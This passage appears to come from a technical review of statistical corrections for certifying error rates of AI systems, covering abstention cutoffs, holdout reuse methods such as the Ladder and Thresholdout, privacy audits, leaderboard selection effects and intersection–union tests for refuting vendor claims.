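For selective error, the size of the correction depends on how many cases a threshold accepts, which may be a small part of the calibration data. If a threshold accepts 400 cases without an error, the upper bound on its selective error is 0.7% when it is the only candidate and 1.9% when it is one of 100 candidates. If it accepts only 40 cases without an error, the bounds are 7.2% and 17.3%, so the correction adds about 10 percentage points instead of about 1.

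The correction can rule out strict thresholds, even though they usually have the lowest selective error. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration cases, the error limit is 5%, and a threshold accepts 10% of cases. If the developer had fixed that threshold in advance, it would pass with no errors among its 100 accepted cases. If the developer chose it from a list of 100 thresholds, it would need at least 149 accepted cases, so it cannot pass even with no errors.

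*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* gives the corresponding minimums for its certificates, which test ten cutoffs with a total failure probability of 10%. The last column applies the same formula to a single cutoff:

| Limit on selective error | Accepted cases needed with no errors, ten cutoffs | Same, one cutoff fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 22 |
| 15% | 29 | 15 |
| 20% | 21 | 11 |
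| 30% | 13 | 7 |

The correction roughly doubles each requirement because the number of cutoffs, K, and 1/δ are both 10, so ln(K/δ) is exactly twice ln(1/δ). The researchers had 300 calibration problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, so a cutoff had to accept at least 15% of the 300 to have any chance of meeting a 10% limit.

The researchers tried to certify nine trained models, each with two caps on output length, at all four limits. On Omni-MATH, 3 of these 72 attempts succeeded, all at the 30% limit. On DAPO, another set of mathematics problems, 49 of 72 succeeded. However, the researchers chose the DAPO analysis after the fact, while they had registered the Omni-MATH cutoffs in advance.

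The failures on Omni-MATH probably happened mainly because the model's answers were too inaccurate for the error limits, rather than because of the correction. With the shorter cap and a cutoff chosen by the paper's main method, the larger model answered 22.5% of the test problems and got about 26% of those answers wrong. In a sample of 300 problems, that would be about 17 errors in 68 answers. If the true selective error were 30%, there would be 17 or fewer errors more than a fifth of the time, so this cutoff would have failed the 30% limit even if it had been the only candidate.

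The paper's main method, conformal risk control, could still set a cutoff there because it limits only the average joint error rate. With a target of 6.5%, it reduced wrong answers from 30.3% of the test problems to 5.8%, but about a quarter of the answers it gave were still wrong.

Extra cases can be cheap when correct answers already exist. The researchers estimate that generating answers to 300 calibration problems with the larger model costs $0.73, so 90 more would cost about 22 cents. But at an acceptance rate of 20%, getting 90 more accepted cases requires labelling 450 more, and if an expert has to judge each one, the labels will cost far more than the computing.

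### Uniform bands and ordered tests for cancer patients

The oncology study gives an idea of a correction's effect on real data by comparing a bootstrap band with a fixed-sequence test and with uncorrected bounds. It does not test the Bonferroni correction, which would presumably have selected fewer patients than the band. Under a normal approximation with a total failure probability of 10%, Bonferroni adds 3.29 standard errors for 200 thresholds, compared with 1.28 for a single threshold.

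The data came from 7,000 patients with advanced lung cancer. In each of 100 random splits, the researchers trained a survival model on 5,000 patients, calibrated the threshold on 1,000 and applied it to the other 1,000. They wanted to select patients of whom at most 10% would have the adverse event within a given time. With a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, the average number selected was:

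| Time horizon | No correction (invalid) | Fixed-sequence test | Bootstrap band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 788 | 740 | 705 |
| 3 months | 446 | 346 | 195 |
| 6 months | 76 | 17 | 9 |
| 9 months | 5 | 0 | 2 |

At two months, most patients are at low risk, and the band reduces the number of patients selected by 11%. At three months, it reduces the number by 56%. That 56% is an average that includes the 15% of splits in which the band selected nobody. In most of the other splits, it selected fewer patients.

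The choice of survival model mattered more than the correction. With a Cox model, a standard regression method for survival times, the band selected 512 patients at three months, more than the 446 that gradient boosting selected with no correction. The band also had a smaller effect with the Cox model, reducing the number selected from 612 to 512, or by 16%. A model that separates high-risk from low-risk patients more clearly leaves a larger gap between the observed event rate and the limit.

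The fixed-sequence test no longer selects more patients than the band when calibration data are scarce. In simulations at the two-month horizon, with 1,000 calibration patients, the test selected 601 patients on average and the band selected 548. With 100 calibration patients, those averages fell to 182 and 267. The test selected at least one patient in only 29% of the smaller samples, compared with 53% for the band.

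Lee and colleagues compared ordered tests with equal division. In fewer than 8% of the calibration samples, the two orders mentioned earlier produced a certificate that equal division had missed.

### Grid-free bounds and held-out checks in privacy audits

Dorseuil and colleagues compared the union bound with the DKW inequality and a held-out check (a bound computed after data splitting). They recomputed six published privacy audits, each at four or five levels of promised privacy, for 25 settings in total. Each audit gives a lower bound on the privacy leakage, ε, so a higher valid bound is more informative.

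They also tried a five-fold method. It divides the data into five parts, chooses a threshold on each part in turn and computes a bound from the other four. It then keeps the best of the five bounds, giving each a fifth of the budget. This is a union bound too, but over five choices instead of a whole grid. Four of the settings, averaged over 16 repetitions, were:

| Audited model | Promised limit on ε | No correction (invalid) | Union bound | DKW | Held-out check | Five-fold |
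|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, clothing images | 8 | Not reported | 1.04 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Convolutional network, photographs | 8 | 6.83 | 3.62 | 5.38 | 3.66 | 4.89 |
| Last layer of an image model | 10 | 9.14 | 7.36 | 7.70 | 7.17 | 8.06 |
| Network for housing data | 24 | 20.02 | 18.16 | 16.92 | 18.32 | 18.94 |

The union bound was not the best valid method in any of the 25 settings, and the five-fold method beat it in all of them. The margin was tiny in some settings and large in others, such as the photographs. A coarser grid might have narrowed the gap, but Dorseuil and colleagues do not state how many thresholds theirs contained.

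DKW requires independent scores, so it applied to only 17 settings. It beat the union bound in 12 and lost in 5, including all four audits of the small network. A likely reason is that the best evidence in those four audits comes from thresholds where one of the attack's error rates is very low, and DKW's fixed margin is too wide there. The audit of the photograph model uses a conversion under which every threshold gives the same bound in theory, so it can use intermediate thresholds, where DKW is relatively tight.

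The held-out check did about as well as the union bound. Its average was higher in 12 settings, lower in 11 and tied in two. But its results varied more. For the photograph model with a promised limit of 16, both methods averaged about 9.5, with a standard deviation of 3.1 for the held-out check and 1.0 for the union bound. An auditor who runs the audit only once is more likely to get an unlucky result with the held-out check.

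A held-out check has a clearer advantage when the list of candidates is long and few cases are accepted. In one such case, Bourigault and colleagues considered 125 rules, and only the held-out check gave a certificate.

### What overlapping errors change

When candidates make mostly the same errors, an unusually easy sample lowers all their error counts at once, and the union bound counts the probability of drawing such a sample once for each candidate.

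To see how similar the candidates must be for this to matter, suppose 100 systems each have an error rate of 10%, every pair has the same correlation between errors, and δ is 5%. Under a normal approximation, a band that accounts for the correlation has the following margins. The last column gives the number of candidates for which a Bonferroni correction would add the same margin.

| Share of one system's errors that another also makes | Margin needed, in standard errors | Equivalent number of candidates |
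|---|---|---|
| 10% (unrelated) | 3.28 | 98 |
| 55% | 3.05 | 43 |
| 91% | 2.37 | 6 |
| 99% | 1.89 | 2 |
| 100% (copies) | 1.64 | 1 |

Bonferroni uses 3.29 in every row. When systems share more than half of their errors, accounting for that overlap narrows the margin by only 7%. The saving reaches 28% when they share about nine-tenths of their errors. The first saving is small because reducing the equivalent number of candidates from 98 to 43 barely changes ln(K/δ).

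A strict threshold and a loose one on the same score can behave quite differently, which can limit how much the correction shrinks. Dorseuil and colleagues simulated 10,000 audits in each of 12 settings where they knew the true privacy level. In one setting with 10,000 scores from each of the two groups, a bound at a fixed threshold was false 0.24% of the time, while the best bound over all thresholds was false 19.4% of the time. About 90 independent attempts, each with a 0.24% chance of failing, would have the same 19.4% chance of at least one failure. With 100 scores per group, the equivalent number of attempts is about 14. Both counts are rough because failures at a fixed threshold were rare and other thresholds may fail at different rates, but they suggest that a large sample can distinguish many thresholds on a single score.

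In the same simulations, the union bound was never false, although the method allowed a 5% failure rate. Overlap explains only part of this, since even bounds at a fixed threshold, which need no correction for choice, were false at most 0.29% of the time. Each audit combines upper bounds on two error rates, which makes the result conservative even with a single threshold.

*SOTA or Luck?* gives an indirect measure for separately built models by estimating that luck raised the top SWE-bench Verified score by about 0.9 percentage points. If the 173 models had been equally good and their errors unrelated, the expected figure would have been about 4.9 points. Shared errors probably explain some of the gap, but so do real differences in quality, and the estimate does not separate the two.

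A developer can get some of the benefit of overlap without estimating correlations by removing near copies from the list before seeing the calibration labels. If 100 prompts share about nine-tenths of their errors, keeping only six of them loses little variety. With a 5% limit and δ = 5%, this cut reduces the number of error-free cases needed from 149 to 94, and the bounds remain exact.

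## Whether the candidate list is fixed before the data are seen

The corrections so far divide δ among K candidates, and K is right only if nobody used the calibration labels to create a candidate. Developers often use those labels to adjust a confidence score, rewrite a prompt after reading its mistakes, or store solved cases in an agent's memory. Each change adds candidates that are not included in K, so the published bound can be false with probability far above δ.

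### Candidates that nobody counted

Suppose a system accepts an answer when a confidence score reaches one of 20 thresholds. The score is a weighted average of the model's stated confidence and a rating from a second model. The developer tries eleven weights on the calibration data, keeps the one that best separates right answers from wrong ones, and divides δ = 5% equally among the 20 thresholds, so each bound gets 0.25%. But the developer could have chosen any of 220 combinations of weight and threshold, so the failure probability could be as high as 220 × 0.25% = 55%.

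The developer can fix this by listing all 220 combinations before seeing the labels. At a 5% risk limit, a combination with no errors then needs 164 accepted cases instead of 117. The developer can still explore the list in any order and use each result to choose the next trial, because all 220 bounds hold simultaneously. The same method works for prompts if the developer writes a fixed set of optional instructions in advance. Eight such instructions, for example, give 256 possible prompts. The bounds do not cover prompts that include an instruction written after reading the failures.

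Memory can make the bound most misleading when it is written after the test data are seen. For example, suppose an agent stores the correct answers to 200 yes/no questions, which are as unpredictable as coin tosses, and the developer then tests it on the same questions. It makes no errors, so the ordinary 95% bound is 1.5%, although its true error rate on new questions is 50%. There are 2^200 possible sets of stored answers, and giving each an equal share of δ raises the bound to 50.7%, which is correct but useless. *CP-Agent* avoids this by using a read-only memory built from older problems.

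Less obvious reuse of held-out data can also mislead. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulation in which an analyst had 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 variables unrelated to the label. The analyst kept only the variables whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both samples, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into one classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out cases was over 63%, although no classifier's expected accuracy on new cases could exceed 50%.

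An ordinary 95% bound, which assumes the classifier was chosen without the held-out labels, would have put this classifier's error rate below 38%. The analyst tested only one finished classifier, but the held-out labels had been used to help choose its variables. There are about 2^2,858 ways to choose 500 variables from 10,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, a union bound over all of them adds about 31 percentage points to the observed error of 37%, so the valid bound is about 68%.

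### Why a shrinking budget is not enough

A developer who keeps adding candidates might use the open-ended division of the budget, which gives the k-th candidate a share of 6δ/(π²k²). The developer then doesn't need to know K in advance, but each candidate must still be fixed without using the labels, because the binomial calculation behind each bound is valid only for such candidates.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how badly this can fail. The data are again 200 yes/no questions with unpredictable answers. The first 400 candidates each answer by a fixed random rule, so each has a true error rate of 50%. The developer sees how many errors each candidate makes, keeps those with fewer than 100, and creates candidate 401, which answers by majority vote among them.

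Each of the selected candidates agrees with the calibration labels slightly more often than chance, and voting combines these small advantages, so candidate 401 makes only about 41 errors on the 200 questions. Even with a share of about 0.00002% of the budget, its upper bound is only about 37%. Its error rate on new questions is 50%, so the bound is false almost every time the developer follows this procedure, even though the shares never add up to more than 5%.

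### Counting every candidate that could have arisen

The union bound can still cover candidates invented along the way if it covers everything the process could have produced. Treat the developer's procedure, however informal, as a rule that turns the feedback so far into the next candidate. If the feedback in each round takes one of r values, there is one possible first candidate, there are at most r possible second candidates, at most r² possible third ones, and so on. Over T rounds the total is at most

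K = 1 + r + r² + … + r^(T − 1).

These candidates form a tree that does not depend on the calibration data. The data determine only which path the developer follows, so it is enough to allot each candidate a failure probability of δ/K. Dwork and colleagues prove more generally that if a failure has probability at most β for every fixed value of the feedback, then its probability when the feedback comes from the data is at most β times the number of possible values. If the developer also uses random numbers or outside ideas that are independent of the calibration data, the argument applies separately to each possible outcome of these.

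The developer does not have to write the tree down, only to count it. The cost depends on how much each round reveals. For 100 rounds, with a 5% risk limit and δ = 5%, the requirements for a candidate with no errors are:

| What the developer learns | Candidates that could arise | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 100 | 149 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the third pass | 166,750 | 293 |
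| Pass or fail in all 100 rounds | About 2^100 | 1,410 |
| Exact number of errors in every round | About 10^424 | About 19,100 |

The first row needs no larger a correction than a list of 100 candidates fixed in advance. If the developer stops at the first pass, the feedback before any later candidate is always a series of failures, so only one candidate can arise in each round. The shrinking shares 6δ/(π²k²) are therefore valid in this case. The second row uses the idea behind Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate, which answers yes/no questions about a held-out sample but limits how often it can give the rarer answer.

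The count is valid only if the developer learns nothing about the labels beyond the agreed feedback. A developer who reads the transcripts of ten failed cases learns much more than the result "fail". In practice, a separate person or program probably has to hold the labels and return only that feedback.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt apply this counting argument to machine learning competitions, in which teams submit predictions again and again and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Their method, the Ladder, works as follows:

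1. The organiser fixes a step size, such as 1 percentage point.
2. If a submission beats the team's previous best error rate by more than the step, the organiser publishes the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the previous best and reveals nothing else.

An error rate can improve by a step of size s only about 1/s times. The rounds in which it improved and the new rates therefore determine the whole history of feedback, however many other submissions there were. Blum and Hardt count the possible histories and take a union bound over them, which shows that the error of the published best score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the organiser publishes every score almost exactly, the majority-vote attack can produce an error that grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

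The guarantee covers only the best score so far. This restriction matters because, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately estimate many more than n² error rates when each candidate may depend on earlier answers. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, justifies the restriction by assuming that researchers care only whether they have beaten the previous best.

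The Ladder's worst-case guarantee is loose at ordinary sample sizes. With 4,000 labels, 1,000 submissions and the best step size, Blum and Hardt's counting argument guarantees the leading score only to within about 22 percentage points at 95% confidence. For 1,000 candidates fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives 3.6 points. A version of the Ladder that sets its own step size did much better than that 22-point bound in a simulated attack with 4,000 labels, but it relies on a significance test that Blum and Hardt call mainly heuristic. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) also finds that the sample size needed under the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

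Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, lets a developer check results from a training sample on a held-out one. For each question, such as a candidate's error rate, it compares the averages on the two samples. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average, so the developer learns only that the two agree. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with random noise added and uses one unit of a fixed allowance. It stops answering when the allowance runs out.

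The proof uses differential privacy, as stable selection does. It allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with the sample size, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the simulation with unrelated variables, Thresholdout reported an accuracy close to 50%. In another, with 20 weakly informative variables, the analyst still found a good classifier.

However, both simulations used less noise and a lower threshold than the proof requires. For 100 questions answered to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the theorem as stated requires about 5.5 million held-out cases, even if the guarantee only has to last until the first overfitted answer. Using a separate sample for each question would take about 166,000 cases in total. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the theorem's constants for direct use, but a developer who needs a certificate cannot replace them with smaller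 ones just because those worked in a simulation.

### Fresh data for each new candidate

The developer can avoid counting possible histories by repeating data splitting in every round and testing each new candidate on fresh cases that did not influence its design. The shares 6δ/(π²k²) are then valid, even if the developer studies each used sample in full before creating the next candidate.

In the example with 100 rounds and equal shares, each round needs 149 error-free cases, or 14,900 in total. That is fewer than the 19,100 needed to reuse one sample while revealing exact error counts, and the developer learns more. If pass-or-fail feedback is enough, reusing one sample needs only 1,410 cases.

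### Cutoffs at fixed ranks of the observed scores

A cutoff may depend on the calibration data if it sits at a fixed rank of the observed scores, such as the 50th highest. *Unanimously Wrong* sets its cutoffs this way to get evenly spaced acceptance rates. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, uses such cutoffs to decide when to trust a language model's reasoning, and proves that they are valid if the calibration cases are independent and no two scores are equal:

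1. Fix a rank k before seeing the data, and let t be the k-th highest calibration score.
2. Given t, the k − 1 cases with higher scores behave like independent draws from all cases that score above t.
3. The number of errors among them is therefore binomial with k − 1 trials, and its error probability is the true selective error at t.
4. The Clopper–Pearson bound fails with probability at most η for every value of t, so it also does when averaged over t.

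With G ranks, the developer gives each a share of δ/G. Using the labels to adjust the score itself would still break the guarantee.

The count excludes the case at the cutoff. Including it is also safe if a case at the cutoff is at least as likely to be wrong as the average case above it, which is usually plausible but not guaranteed.

This argument does not extend to fixed-sequence testing, whose proof relies on the first unsafe candidate being fixed in advance. With rank-based cutoffs, that candidate can vary from sample to sample. Balaji also tried starting the sequence at the first rank that passed. This raised the average acceptance rate from 21% to 43% across seven models and three kinds of confidence score, but there is no proof that it is valid.

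Balaji's valid alternative takes the cutoffs from training data. It starts the sequence at a cutoff that should accept enough calibration cases to pass, which avoids the early failures that stopped ordered tests in previous examples. When the risk limit was three-quarters of each model's overall error rate, this method had an average acceptance rate of 16%, compared with 5% for the union bound.

### How much undeclared selection matters in practice

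Outsiders may not know how many candidates a developer tried before publishing a score on a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes determine each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

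Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could affect a score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. If those margins are 95% intervals and the votes are independent, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

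Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Part of that gap may be real, since users may prefer one version. The simulated gains are harder to use because the paper gives two conflicting figures, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. Singh and colleagues also could not see the companies' private scores, so they show that companies had the opportunity to select but not how much selection raised any published score. Several of them work at Cohere, which has models on the same leaderboard.

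Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden variants a developer could have chosen from before its published lead stopped being evidence that it had a better model than its rival. They examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different organisations on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. Only 3 of the leads passed an uncorrected 5% significance test. The typical lead was about a sixth of its standard error, so most differences between neighbouring ranks were weak evidence of a better model even if no hidden selection had taken place.

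After a Bonferroni correction for selection among 27 variants, only one of the three remaining leads still passes. The top-ranked model's lead would pass with up to 11 hidden variants under Bonferroni, and with somewhat more if the variants' scores were strongly correlated. For it to pass with 27, every pair of hidden variants would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for other estimated quantities. Nobody outside the company can check whether the correlations are that high.

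The correlation between variants is also easy to misjudge. In one family of fine-tuned models, it was 0.90 across all questions but only 0.46 for the average score that would determine the ranking. One benchmark, with 9% of the questions, produced 91% of the random variation in that average. A developer who pooled all the questions would conclude that the variants were almost copies and make too small a correction for choosing among them.

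Yang and Chen's calculation assumes a fixed set of hidden variants, so it does not apply if a company used benchmark results to design new ones. The figure of 27 variants comes from Chatbot Arena, and Yang and Chen have no evidence that anyone tested that many for the leaderboard they audited.

Heavy reuse of a test set sometimes does little harm. Blum and Hardt examined a competition on predicting photo quality in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, scored publicly on 3,600 cases and privately on another 8,400. The leading teams' public scores did not exceed their private scores by more than chance would explain. This may be because participants who only check whether they have beaten their previous best learn little about the labels, as under the Ladder.

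Replications of older image benchmarks support the same conclusion. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too, and their lead was often larger. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old test sets, that lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

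These results are reassuring about rankings, but they do not justify leaving candidates out of K. A certificate has to hold even when a developer studies every failure, which may reveal much more about the test set's labels than researchers' good-faith reuse does.

### Several certificates without a joint budget

Even if each certificate counts its candidates correctly, the chance that at least one is false can grow with the number of certificates a developer seeks. Suppose a company seeks separate certificates for 20 subject areas, each with its own calibration sample and δ = 5%. If its system is just above the risk limit in every area, up to one certificate will be false on average, and the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 64%. To limit that chance to 5%, the company must divide δ among all 20 areas in advance. Dividing it equally raises the minimum number of error-free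 cases needed in each area from 59 to 117 at a 5% risk limit.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* presents as an advantage that operators can change the risk target or the subject by recalibrating one cutoff, without retraining the model. Each recalibration has its own guarantee, which holds on average but does not cover an operator who picks a target after comparing the acceptance rates at several targets.

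Readers also tend to see only the cases in which a method produced a certificate. Balaji shows that if a method issues a certificate with probability q, up to δ/q of the issued certificates can be false. In one simulation with δ = 10%, the method issued a certificate in only 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those certificates were false. The method was still valid, because it issued a false certificate in only about 0.3% of all samples, well below the 10% allowed. Most of the false certificates were not far off, with a median true error rate 1.11 times the limit. Balaji recommends reporting how often the method would issue a certificate, which a developer can estimate roughly by simulation before collecting any calibration labels.

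### Cases from a different population

However δ is divided, the error bound may not hold if the cases the system meets in use differ from those used for calibration. Balaji calibrated cutoffs on grade-school mathematics problems and applied them to the same models' answers on other reasoning tasks. The risk limit was each model's overall error rate on the mathematics problems. In 45 of the 72 combinations of model, task and confidence score, the model's overall error rate on the new task was above this limit, and in 40 of those the error rate among accepted answers was also above it. In the 27 combinations where the new task was easier, the error rate among accepted answers never exceeded the limit. The cutoffs also no longer lowered the error rate much, since the typical error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the rate for all answers on the new task.

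A developer can make a system's answers differ from the calibration sample without changing the task. A common way to improve answers is to generate several and keep the one with the highest confidence score. This makes high-scoring wrong answers more common than they were in the calibration sample. When Balaji kept the best of 32 answers, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the limit in one case, though it hardly changed in another. Calibrating on answers selected in the same way restores the guarantee, but the average acceptance rate fell to 0.5% or less in three of the four main cases.

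## Refuting a claim that some permitted rule meets the standard

Suppose a vendor claims that its system can be set up to accept at least half of all cases with a selective error of at most 10%, and lists the permitted rules for accepting or declining a case. To refute this claim, an auditor has to show that every rule on the list fails, because if only one fails, the vendor can point to another. Cieślak and Czyżewski show that this requires no correction for the number of rules, although a richer list still takes more data to refute.

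### The intersection–union test

Suppose the vendor claims that some permitted rule has an acceptance rate of at least κ and a selective error of at most α. The auditor draws a fresh labelled sample and, for each rule, computes an upper bound on the acceptance rate and a lower bound on the selective error, each with failure probability δ/2. A rule fails the standard if its upper bound on acceptance is below κ or its lower bound on error is above α. The auditor rejects the claim only if every rule fails.

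Suppose the list contains three thresholds, the auditor has 500 cases, and δ is 5%:

| Threshold | Accepted cases | Acceptance rate, at most | Errors | Selective error, at least | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 450 | 92.5% | 72 | 12.7% | Too many errors |
| 0.80 | 300 | 64.3% | 42 | 10.3% | Too many errors |
| 0.95 | 150 | 34.2% | 9 | 2.8% | Accepts too few cases |

All three rules fail, so the auditor rejects the claim. With a Bonferroni correction for three rules, the lower bound on error at 0.80 would have been 9.6%, and the auditor could not have rejected the claim.

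The auditor can also report the smallest lower bound on error, here 10.3%, among the rules whose upper bound on acceptance reaches κ. With probability at least 1 − δ, no rule on the list that accepts a share κ of cases has a selective error below this bound. The same audit therefore tests any error limit α the vendor might claim at that acceptance rate.

### Why the number of rules needs no correction

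Suppose the vendor's claim is true. Then at least one rule accepts a share κ or more of all cases with a selective error of α or less. Choose one such rule and call it the witness. The auditor doesn't know which rule it is, but the choice depends only on the population, so the witness doesn't change with the auditor's sample.

The auditor rejects the claim only if every rule fails, including the witness. The witness fails only if its upper bound on acceptance is below its true acceptance rate or its lower bound on error is above its true error. Each event has probability at most δ/2, so the auditor rejects a true claim with probability at most δ. This holds even if the bounds for all the other rules are false.

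A developer who certifies a pick does need a correction, because a single unsafe candidate that looks safe by chance can produce a false certificate, whereas a false rejection requires all the rules to look bad at once. The proof for fixed-sequence testing also relies on one candidate that the population determines, the first unsafe one in the order.

Even with data splitting, the auditor has to refute every permitted rule. Choosing one rule on one sample and showing on another that it fails refutes only that rule.

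*Familial inference* (2022) credits the intersection–union test to Roger Berger, who introduced it in 1982. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), a company running an online experiment looks for an improvement on at least one measure and for evidence that certain others have not got much worse. It makes the usual correction for the improvement tests, dividing the permitted failure probability among them, but each of the other tests can use the full probability because they must all succeed.

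The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same reasoning in its 2022 guidance on drug trials. If a drug must improve two outcomes, the FDA says there is "only one path" to success and no correction is needed. But if two independent tests each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is only 64%. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions a proposal to compensate by making each test less strict, but the FDA does not accept this proposal.

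An auditor cannot safely do this either. If the witness only just meets the standard and every other rule is certain to fail, the chance of a false rejection equals the chance that the witness fails. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) proves that in this kind of situation the whole test's error rate equals the rate allowed for a single test.

### Why a richer list still takes more data

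The proof limits how often the auditor rejects a true claim, but the auditor's chance of rejecting a false claim depends on the length of the list. Cieślak and Czyżewski study rules that accept scores in up to K separate intervals (K is not the number of candidates here), such as 0.3 to 0.5 and everything above 0.8. An ordinary threshold uses one interval.

In one simulation, the system errs on 25% of cases whatever the score, so every rule has the same error rate. The vendor claims that some rule accepts 75% of cases with an error of at most 20%. With 300 cases, the auditor refuted this claim in 23.1% of audits when rules could use one interval, 7.6% with two, 4.7% with three and 4.4% with four. Refutations became rarer because extra intervals gave the vendor more ways to decline the scores where errors happened to be common in the sample. The same selection bias makes the best of many candidates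 look too good.

The test cannot reject the claim while any rule meets the standard on the audit sample itself, because the lower bound on error is never above the observed error and the upper bound on acceptance is never below the observed rate. The auditor therefore needs enough cases for even the luckiest rule to look bad. The required number grows roughly as

n ∝ K(1 − κ) / (κγ²),

where γ is the margin by which the claim is false. More exactly, every rule that accepts at least κ − γ of cases has a selective error of at least α + γ.

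The factors K and γ² come from how far the lucky rule's observed error falls below its true error. When κ is one half, this gap is about √(K/n). It has to be smaller than the margin γ, so n must be at least about K/γ², which quadruples when γ is halved.

For a rule that accepts exactly a share κ of cases, the factor (1 − κ)/κ is the odds that it declines a case. The factor equals 1 at κ = 0.5, 1/9 at 0.9 and 1/19 at 0.95. Rules that must accept 95% of cases can differ only in which 5% they decline, so chance can create only small differences between them. Errors in the declined region, as a share of all cases, vary by about √(K(1 − κ)/n), and dividing by κ converts this to selective error. Setting the result equal to γ gives the formula with κ² instead of κ in the denominator, which changes the answer by at most a factor of two when κ is at least one half.

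The penalty for refuting a claim grows in proportion to K, but the number of rules grows much faster. If the auditor divides the scores into 57 cells, there are about 1,650 rules with one interval and 1.96 billion with up to four. The logarithm of the number of rules rises only about threefold, so the penalty for refuting is similar in kind to the logarithmic penalty for certifying.

Cieślak and Czyżewski prove the formula up to logarithmic factors, provided that K is large, α is not close to 0 or 1, and γ is small compared with both κ/log K and (1 − κ)/log K. Under these conditions, no valid audit can reliably refute every claim that is false by γ with substantially fewer cases than the formula gives, even if the auditor knows the distribution of scores. The theorem does not give usable constants, so an auditor can use it to see how the sample should grow but not to calculate its size.

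If the list is flexible enough, the claim is almost impossible to refute. *Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) studies lower bounds on the error of the best model in a class. Suppose the class can fit 100 million cases without an error, and the auditor has 1,000 cases and δ = 5%. By the paper's theorem, any valid method has at most a 5.5% chance of showing that the best model's true error is above zero, even when it is.

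### How the cost changes with the acceptance rate

Cieślak and Czyżewski tested the formula in simulations where the true error was 14% at every score and the vendor claimed 10%. They divided the scores into 64 equal cells and estimated how many cases the auditor needs for an 80% chance of refuting the claim:

| Intervals allowed (K) | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.7 | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
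| 1 | 1,958 | 1,070 | 755 | 656 |
| 2 | 3,092 | 1,847 | 973 | 839 |
| 4 | 4,414 | 2,737 | 1,316 | 977 |
| 8 | 6,151 | 3,458 | 1,568 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 7,389 | 3,921 | 1,580 | 1,024 |

Going from one interval to four takes 2,456 extra cases at κ = 0.5 and 321 at κ = 0.95, a 7.7-fold difference. Scaling by the odds alone would give a 19-fold difference. Dividing by a further logarithmic factor removes most of the gap. Related theory suggests this factor, but the proof does not establish it.

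The simulations give weaker evidence that the extra cost grows in proportion to K. At κ = 0.5, going from 8 intervals to 16 raises the extra cost by only about 30%. With 64 cells, additional intervals eventually offer few new choices, and at κ = 0.95 a rule can decline only about three cells.

### Whether a different audit could avoid the cost

Suppose one rule accepts the upper half of the scores and another accepts the lower half, and the vendor claims that at least one of them has an error of at most 10%. In one population, the error is 5% in the upper half and 25% in the lower half. In a second, these rates are reversed. The claim is true in both. In a third, the error is 15% everywhere, so the claim is false, but this population is the average of the other two. Whatever quantity the auditor measures on each case, its average in the third population lies between its averages in the first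 two. A simple average therefore cannot distinguish the third population from both of the others, and the auditor has to look at how errors cluster across cases.

With K such pairs of regions, there are 2^K populations in which the claim is true. An auditor who knows exactly what the population looks like when the claim is false can still test for clustering with a number of cases proportional to √K/γ² instead of K/γ². Any method that does not reject while some rule looks good on the sample, including the intersection–union test, Bonferroni and the DKW inequality, needs the larger number.

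Cieślak and Czyżewski also construct an audit that achieves the smaller rate for small γ without this knowledge, provided errors are unrelated to the score. It rejects the claim if the overall error is clearly above α and a statistical test finds no relation between scores and errors. This is valid because, if the claim were true, the witness would have a lower error than the system as a whole, which requires such a relation. But confidence scores are useful only when they are related to errors. On all four real datasets in the study, a standard test detected the relation in every one of 200 samples of 500 cases. When errors may vary with the score in an unknown way, the linear dependence on K is unavoidable in the worst case, up to a logarithm.

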